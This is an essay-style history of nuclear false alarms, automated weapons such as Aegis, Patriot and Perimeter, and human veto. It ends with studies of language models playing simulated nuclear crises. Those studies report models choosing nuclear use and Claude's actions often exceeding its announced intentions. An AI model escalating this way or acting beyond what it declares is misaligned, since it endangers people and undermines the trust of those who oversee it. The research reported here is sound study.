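Officers routinely dismissed possible attacks. They held 78 missile display conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. Few of these conferences escalated.

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a large Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, got into NORAD's live warning system. It appeared on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference.

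Brown's explanation reached Carter with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong, because some sensors also sent data to them directly. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles. The conference concluded that there was no attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared. An assessment that long would leave the president no time in the timetable above.

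Accounts conflict on how far the response went. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had increased their alert. But according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

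Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later wrote, in a letter published by the National Security Archive, that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. Brown had told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) describes two more occasions, on 5 and 6 March 1980, when test data entered the system as real data.

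The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a failing 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see what the other posts were seeing.

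At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. When SAC telephoned NORAD, officers there had no sign of an attack. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's later showed 220 that had supposedly landed. Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and each post's display showed a different attack.

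Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, calling the conference led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. SAC stood its crews down 33 minutes after the first false display. Three days later NORAD ran the equipment again to find the fault. A program that technicians had installed to catch the error failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

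The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Starting the engines protected the bombers, and an attack would have required many more steps. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of missiles. After June, he normally had to compare NORAD's data with the direct reports from the sensors first. The senators were less sure that officers would recognise a real attack if stray data came before it. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

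During one of these alarms, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at about three in the morning to report some 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Robert Gates, later a CIA director, told the story in his memoirs and linked it to exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive dated it to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of night and the counts of 200 and 2,020. On either date, the warning was false, and duty officers had doubted it almost from the start.

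### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that checked such reports. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds above a Montana missile base reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. The Soviet Union had chosen the satellites' viewing angle to keep out such background light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the base and the satellite could line up.

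Petrov judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have begun a war with many more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing when the missiles should have come into view.

Petrov, whom popular accounts often credit with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, explains that his duty was to report the signal to a higher centre, which would have compared it with other sensors before informing the country's leaders. The satellite system was still undergoing trials. It is unclear how ready those leaders were to fire on warning. Soviet planners had long expected to absorb an attack before retaliating, though by the early 1980s they had some ability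 to launch during one. Petrov's judgment mattered because it reached his superiors along with the alarm, but several other people would have had to make mistakes before a war began.

Petrov's reasoning also shows a drawback of limited nuclear options, which might make a war easier to stop but also make a small false alarm easier to believe. The United States had been preparing attacks with a handful of weapons since 1974, so a real American attack could have consisted of five missiles. If Petrov had believed that American leaders might use such an option, the small number would have given him less reason to doubt the satellites.

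### Bracken and Blair on alerts

Paul Bracken, an American political scientist, was more concerned with how two alerted forces might affect each other than with any single alarm. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), he argued that each superpower had closely linked its warning sensors to its own weapons, and that these sensors also linked it to the other side. If American commanders received an ambiguous warning in a crisis, they might disperse bombers, send submarines to sea and put command posts in the air. Soviet sensors would detect these movements, which look much the same whether the purpose is to survive an attack or to prepare one. Soviet commanders might then protect their own forces, which American sensors would detect in turn. Sensible precautions by each side could therefore bring both closer to war.

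An alert also gives more officers the means to act, because headquarters may not survive. In peacetime, rules and physical barriers keep weapons, codes and permission to fire apart, and an alert removes some of these barriers. Bracken compared the president's command centre in such a crisis to a safety catch that holds back many triggers. If an attack destroyed the centre, those officers might fire without its orders, and even an intact centre might struggle to make all of them stand down.

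The take-off of Pacific Command's aircraft in June 1980 is a small example of a precaution that continued after the reason for it had gone, but it involved only one side. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the November 1979 alarm after American newspapers reported it, and there is no firm evidence that Soviet sensors detected the alert at the time. Fully testing Bracken's mechanism would require both countries to be on high alert during a serious crisis. The closest case, the Cuban missile crisis, ended before either side had the sensor networks he described.

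In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) and *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair looked for the danger inside each military organisation. He argued, as Desmond Ball had, that the American command system was easier to destroy than the weapons it controlled. SAC still had orders to destroy a long list of targets with high assurance. If it waited for an attack to land, it would lose many missiles and perhaps the means of sending orders to the rest. Its staff could carry out these orders only by launching before the attack landed, so they built their timings, training and briefings around an early launch. A president could still choose to wait, but would learn during the crisis that the prepared plan would then probably fail.

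Blair's own career supports part of this account. He recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, several years before the option entered the SIOP. Training for launch on warning does not show that a president would order it, and successive administrations have said that they do not rely on it. Chambers and colleagues also point to improvements in training, which now focuses less on a single massive attack. But they agree with Blair that a president who feared losing control of the forces might feel pressure to act early.

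### Locks and advance permission

Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) examines who can prevent a launch and distinguishes two ways for civilian leaders to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, officers cannot use the weapons without the leaders' direct participation, for example because the leaders hold the codes. This reduces the risk of unauthorised use. Under delegative control, leaders set the policy and trust officers to carry it out, which reduces the risk that an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders. Feaver expected governments to delegate more when warning times were short and leaders were vulnerable, and less when civilians and officers distrusted each other.

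Permissive action links, which are coded locks built into nuclear weapons, are the clearest case of assertive control. A crew holding a weapon cannot set it off without a code from higher authority. In late 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, in one case guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Engineers later designed versions that disabled the weapon after several wrong codes.

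The Navy did not fit such locks to its submarine missiles during the Cold War. It argued that a submarine might lose contact with headquarters and that a launch already required several members of the crew to cooperate. Blair later wrote that SAC had set the unlock codes for Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that they could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the formally assertive control of the Minuteman missiles was delegative in practice.

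Predelegation is the plainest form of delegative control. Eisenhower approved the first such instructions in the late 1950s, and Johnson's Furtherance instructions of 1964 continued the practice. According to Blair, commanders with this authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for it to cause massive destruction. The same presidents also paid for the locks. They used the locks to keep a rogue officer from firing and predelegation to make sure that a loyal officer could, the two aims that conflict in the always/never dilemma.

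Neither arrangement deals with a false alarm that the president believes. In that case the president would release the codes, the locks would open as designed, and the crews would be obeying a lawful order. Predelegation might reduce this danger, because a president who knows that others can retaliate has less reason to hurry, but it also gives more people the authority to make the same mistake.

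### Sagan's test of two theories

Scott Sagan, who had published Kennedy's SIOP-62 briefing, asked in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) whether organisations could keep such systems safe. He tested two theories about dangerous technologies against the record of American nuclear operations.

Researchers who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers had described "high reliability organisations" that ran hazardous systems for years with very few serious accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup parts and people, constant training that let junior staff make good decisions, and a habit of learning from errors. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and are so tightly connected that a failure spreads before people can stop it. Backups can make this worse by adding complexity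 and hiding faults. Sagan added that organisations have other goals besides safety, and that people conceal mistakes when they expect blame.

Both theories allow for decades without an accidental nuclear war, so Sagan looked at near-accidents to decide between them. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar crew in New Jersey was running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. For a few minutes the crew mistakenly reported a real missile heading for Florida. In 1979, test data again caused a false warning of an attack. Sagan had expected the record to favour the optimists, but concluded that Perrow's theory explained it better.

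The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support both theories in part. Separate lines from the sensors let officers reject the false data within minutes, as the high-reliability researchers would predict. But the June alarms came from messages meant to keep the warning lines reliable, and the search for the fault led to a second alert of the bombers. Learning was also uneven. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, traced long-standing problems with NORAD's computers to fragmented management and to a rule requiring standard machines unsuited to its work. The auditors blamed the false alarms themselves on procedural errors and software design, and considered them preventable.

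Sagan also argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was possible, since a Soviet submarine had fired four missiles during training on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. One of them briefly seemed to threaten the United States.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on the political situation. Suppose a false alarm occurs on one day in 1,000 and a real attack would always cause an alarm. If officers put the chance of an attack that day at one in a million, any alarm is about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. If a crisis leads them to put the chance at one in 1,000, an alarm is about equally likely to be real or false, and it justifies a much stronger response even though the sensors have not changed. An independent second sensor would resolve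 most of the doubt, provided its data did not pass through the same faulty computer.

Critics of Sagan's approach can reply that near-accidents are also evidence of safety, since people stopped every one of them. Chambers and colleagues make a version of this argument, noting that officers have correctly identified every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision. This good record comes mostly from periods when nobody expected an attack, so it gives less reason for confidence about a crisis in which officers have only minutes and already believe war is likely.

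### The comparison with July 1914

Writers on nuclear war, including Bracken, often compared these dangers with the start of the First World War. In 1914 the European powers had detailed plans for calling up their armies and moving them by rail. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), the British historian A.J.P. Taylor argued that statesmen lost control of events because of these plans. Each government feared falling behind if it delayed. Under Germany's plan, mobilisation led directly to an attack, because German troops had to pass through Luxembourg and Belgium to strike France before Russia was ready.

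The best-known evidence is an exchange in Berlin on 1 August 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II had just ordered mobilisation when a telegram from his ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep the French out of the war if Germany did not attack them. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that this was impossible because the deployment had taken a year to plan, and changing it would produce a disorganised crowd of armed men without supplies.

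Moltke's answer reflected an earlier decision more than the limits of the railways. The general staff had kept an alternative plan for a main deployment in the east but stopped updating it in 1913. After the war the former head of its railway section argued that the staff could still have moved most of the army east. The Kaiser also stopped part of the plan by ordering a division not to enter Luxembourg, over Moltke's protests, although a few soldiers had already crossed the border. Late that evening he learned that the British offer had been a misunderstanding and told Moltke to go ahead.

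Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, challenged the wider claim in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He argued that the leaders understood what mobilisation would mean and chose it anyway. On 29 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned Russia that further mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. That evening Tsar Nicholas II cancelled an order for general mobilisation. He approved it again the next day, after his foreign minister argued that war was coming and that Russia had to be ready. The tsar was able to cancel the order and then reissue it, so he had not lost control of his army. On Trachtenberg's reading, the generals gave advice, sometimes forcefully, but politicians made the decisions.

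His argument is stronger on the general meaning of mobilisation than on the details. Some historians believe that Bethmann learned only on 31 July that the plan required an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège in the first few days. If so, he knew that mobilisation meant war but not how soon his army would invade neutral Belgium, which helped bring Britain into the war. The tsar also had less choice because nobody had prepared the Russian plan for partial use, and his generals had told him that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one.

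Trachtenberg's reply weakens the claim that rigid plans start wars by themselves, and it makes leaders more responsible for the plans they accept. A plan can make one course easy and another nearly impossible, but leaders who know this in advance can demand alternatives or avoid the step that triggers it. Germany dropped its alternative plan in 1913, in peacetime, when a chancellor still had time to object. The chiefs also approved SIOP-62 in peacetime, when there was still time to object, but most of its critics had a chance to study it only after that approval.

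The reply is weaker against launch under attack. The leaders of 1914 had days to exchange telegrams, and the armies mobilising across their borders were real. A president with two minutes to decide could understand the consequences of an order just as clearly and still give it in response to a false warning.

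## Automatic and supervised weapons, 1985 to 2003

Leaders who expect an attack to destroy their command system have a reason to fire before it lands. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had partly addressed this problem with Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders to its missiles even if its leaders were dead. Crews on American ships and in air-defence batteries had only minutes or seconds to shoot at incoming aircraft and missiles, so the Navy and Army gave computers much of the work of finding, tracking and sorting targets. The crews kept a formal role in the decision to fire, but they still shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003.

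### Perimeter

In peacetime, Soviet missile equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that leaders who received an alarm could send a "preliminary command", which opened the launch channels but did not order a launch. The General Staff, the central military headquarters, would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to retaliate. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to issue the launch order, but only after it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leaders and the General Staff's main command post were gone.

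*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes what Perimeter did once someone had switched it on. It used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found one, it tested the links to the General Staff's war room. If the links still worked, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, because officials who could order a counterattack were probably still alive. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty at the system's post.

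Communications rockets would have carried the launch order to the missiles. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a test on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent an activating message, including part of the unlock codes, to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. In a war, such rockets would have crossed all the Soviet missile fields in about 30 minutes, and the missiles below would have fired without any action by their crews.

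Blair and Podvig disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Blair, who had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". Podvig replied in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) that Perimeter was only a communication system and had never had an automatic response. He cited a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, the Communist Party official responsible for military industry, complained that leaders had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Belyakov wrote this after the 1984 test, so he evidently did not think Perimeter was such a system.

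Both men accept that the rockets could launch missiles without the local crews. They disagree partly over whether someone first had to decide to send the order, and Belyakov's complaint supports Podvig on that point. But Podvig writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the reserve post's crew had. A crew with orders to launch once every item on a checklist was complete would have been part of the system but had little to decide.

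According to Thompson, Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, believed that Perimeter had worked well as a "self-deterrent", a restraint on the Soviet Union's own leaders. Leaders who might otherwise have fired on a warning they doubted, fearing that they would lose the chance if they waited, could activate Perimeter and wait for proof. This could work even while Perimeter was secret, but the Soviet Union would have had to reveal the system to deter an American attack on its leadership. Belyakov's proposal included notifying the adversary.

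Leaders would have felt that relief only if they trusted the rest of the system. According to Podvig, the Soviet military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but planned to destroy 80 American targets with the survivors and did not feel forced to use its weapons early. But in an interview record published by the National Security Archive, Dr Surikov, a Soviet specialist, says that well-informed leaders did not believe their communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively, so they relied mainly on pre-emption. If he was right, Perimeter would have calmed them less than Yarynich supposed.

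Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was unknowable but clearly rose in a crisis, when leaders were most likely to activate the system. They might have done so readily, because the preliminary command did not order an attack. A 2007 essay in Slate asked whether an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion could set the system off. It should not have, unless leaders had already activated Perimeter. This protection was weaker during a crisis because the remaining conditions were not independent. A single explosion in Moscow could trigger the sensors, kill the leaders and cut the links to the war room. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated. The crew of an isolated post would have had much less information to make that judgment.

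### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis is a US Navy system that combines radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The Vincennes shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard.

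Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team used the ship's data tapes to compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew believed. Times below are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
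|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | An operator soon began to report a descent |
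| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The F-14 report probably came from a second aircraft. The airliner was transmitting only a "Mode III" code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The identification operator had selected the airliner on his console, but the separate receiver that read identification codes did not follow it automatically, and he left that receiver set to the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Investigators thought the receiver had picked up a military "Mode II" code from an aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis system never linked that code to the airliner. The operator also checked a timetable of commercial flights, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

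The altitude error had a different cause. Four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but crew members had to read changes in altitude on smaller displays at their own consoles. One operator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, though his display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that stress and his belief that the aircraft was an F-14 had led him to distort the data to fit an attack, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him, and testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

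Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats on his own screen. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks. Rogers had known of the possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that the first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before that decision.

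People had to take many steps before the missiles could launch, but none of these steps tested whether the target was a fighter. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times while a colleague struggled to complete the authorisation. Regional headquarters approved the plan to fire, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first, but could not verify the ship's information in time.

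An officer on the Vincennes stood up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. About 18 miles away, two crew members on the frigate USS Sides thought the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrim flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat. The inquiry's timeline does not show that either judgment reached Rogers.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Crowe thought correcting either error would probably not have changed the outcome. The aircraft had left an airfield that the Iranian military used, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and even a climbing aircraft could attack.

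Crowe's argument depends on the assumption that the aircraft was hostile. Under a standing instruction, the crew labelled every aircraft leaving Iran as an assumed enemy, and the label stayed unless someone found evidence against it. The airliner could do little to supply that evidence in seven minutes, and its pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency radio channel. Crist ordered the instruction corrected, and this may have mattered as much as any improvement in reading altitudes.

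The first public account repeated the crew's version. Crowe first described an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the tapes showed that the airliner passed through that altitude while falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Without the tapes, investigators might have concluded that the crew had correctly followed accurate data.

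Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the inquiry had faulted the operators and not Aegis. But the displays made some of the mistakes easier to make and harder to notice. Crowe himself recommended putting vital information on the large screens, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that it planned psychological testing for operators.

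### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computers track and classify targets and can launch interceptors. In automatic mode, it fires unless its crew stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS 2017). Three airmen died, including the F-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

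The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot's assigned role in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. The board described the operating procedure as "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in this war many friendly aircraft were flying.

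Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18 percent of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two of 11. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, though the rate would be higher if it counted only flights within reach of a battery. Because Patriot engaged so few targets, friendly aircraft could make up a large share of them even if the system rarely misidentified one.

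The crews had few ways to check the software. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displayed the computers' conclusions as icons, so an operator saw the label "missile" more easily than the reasons for it. Patriot also exchanged coded signals with aircraft to identify friendly ones, but the board found that this equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars and headquarters were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

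The board's public summary gives no decision time for either crew. A ballistic missile falling at 1.5 kilometres a second would cover 90 kilometres in a minute, and the interceptor would have to launch well before the missile arrived. The false labels therefore also made it appear that the crews had less time to decide than they really did. Had they known the target was an aircraft, they could have taken longer to identify it, or left it alone.

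Training had made this harder. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling Patriot had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air "have atrophied". Drawing on more than 35 years of work with Army air defences, Hawley argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. If Hawley is right, more control would achieve little without the training.

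### When a person can use a veto

A person has a formal veto if the rules allow them to refuse. To use it, they need enough time, information without the original error, the training to interpret that information, and permission to go against the default.

Extra time helps little without better information. Rogers gained more than a minute by holding fire at 20 miles, but his crew gave him more mistaken reports in that time. Headquarters gave a second human approval based on the same reports, so it added almost no protection. The Soviet officer who doubted the satellite alarm in 1983 had better information because he could compare the alarm with ground radars.

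Training determines whether a person can recognise that something is wrong, and it has to include cases in which the right answer is not to fire. A crew that has practised only scenarios in which the missile is real has mostly practised agreeing with the software, which makes automation bias harder to distinguish from following instructions.

Permission to hold fire depends partly on which mistakes an organisation punishes or fears. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. The Navy then gave commanders in the Gulf revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews. Rogers was free to hold fire, but if he was wrong his ship might be hit. It is unclear whether the Perimeter crew's instructions allowed them to refuse once the system's conditions had been met.

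Other armed forces have had these problems too. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines Flight 655 and the Patriot losses alongside the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. It treats some of the difficulties as inherent in how people and machines work together. Armed forces could look for them in exercises by inserting false targets and counting how often crews refuse to fire. If crews almost never refuse when they should, their formal power of veto provides little protection in practice.

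### The case for automation

Defenders of automatic weapons can reply that a slow human check may leave no defence at all. Crowe pointed out that Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles could reach their targets in seconds, and he considered Aegis the best protection against them. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. If crews had stopped to question each warning, some missiles might have got through.

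Machines may also make fewer errors than people. Aegis correctly recorded that Flight 655 was climbing while frightened people insisted that it was diving. More trust in the computer might have saved 290 lives, whereas less trust in Patriot might have saved three. But Aegis had measured an altitude, while Patriot's software had inferred what an object was, using criteria that could fail in situations its designers did not expect. Crowe noted that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft. A machine that measures accurately may still misidentify targets, and one that performs well against missiles may still fire on friendly aircraft.

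The need for speed is also a much weaker reason to automate nuclear retaliation than air defence. An interceptor fired a minute late may miss the incoming missile, but a country can retaliate hours after an attack if some of its weapons and communications survive. Perimeter was meant to allow that delay. In principle, its crew could have had longer to think than Rogers or the Patriot operators, but they would have had to decide without word from their leaders or contact with headquarters.

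## Experiments with AI in simulated crises, 2023 to 2026

Aegis, Patriot and Perimeter did narrow jobs that engineers had specified in advance, but an officer can ask a language model much broader questions, such as which of several attacks a president should order. From 2023, researchers tested how language models answer such questions by having them play national leaders or their advisers in fictional crises.

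How often AI models chose to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on how researchers set up the test. In three studies from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 2 percent of answers in one, in 9 of the 14 times it played a leader in another, and in more than 90 percent of runs in the third. Separate experiments measured how people respond to a machine's advice, but the tasks were far simpler than a nuclear crisis.

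### The first studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with eight invented countries, all played by copies of one language model. Each game lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and played each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games. They told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

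The researchers gave each action a score for severity: minus 2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. These are the averages for the neutral opening:

| Model | Violent actions per game | Nuclear actions per game | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
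| Claude 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the simulations, it used nuclear weapons far more than the other models, which suggests that this training made a large difference.

The escalation score adds up a country's actions, so it is a poor guide to which model was most dangerous. GPT-4 never attacked anyone but scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 Chat, which sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and its smaller moves added up to more than Llama's rare attacks.

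In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how national security experts and language models played the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that varied from model to model.

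The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they wrote a discussion among team members or only stated the team's decision. In the written discussions, the imaginary players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds did not reproduce the differences among real players. Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies, but later researchers faced the same problems with scoring and prompting.

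### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne had no human players for comparison.

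On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a severity score but showed the models only the descriptions.

He counted tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, where neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, and the table shows how often it reached each level.

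| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The first column may overstate actual nuclear use because some of the games it counts may have involved no nuclear explosion. Payne set the threshold for the count at 450 on his scale, but two options above it, at 850 and 950, are threats and preparations for a strike. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

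The models never chose any of the eight concessions among their 30 options. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of actions. Opponents stepped down after only 25 percent of nuclear moves, including threats, and after 18 percent of moves at or above the threshold for nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave the 25 percent figure as the response to nuclear use.

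The models' announcements were also unreliable when they mattered most. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the scale, where the options became nuclear, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. An opponent who had noticed this pattern would have had good reason to doubt any promise by Claude to keep a nuclear attack limited.

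GPT-5.2's play differed most between games with and without a deadline. In games without a deadline, it lost all four contests with other models and crossed the threshold for nuclear use once in the six times it played a leader. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the threshold every time. Payne suggests that training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

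### How rules and prompts can produce escalation

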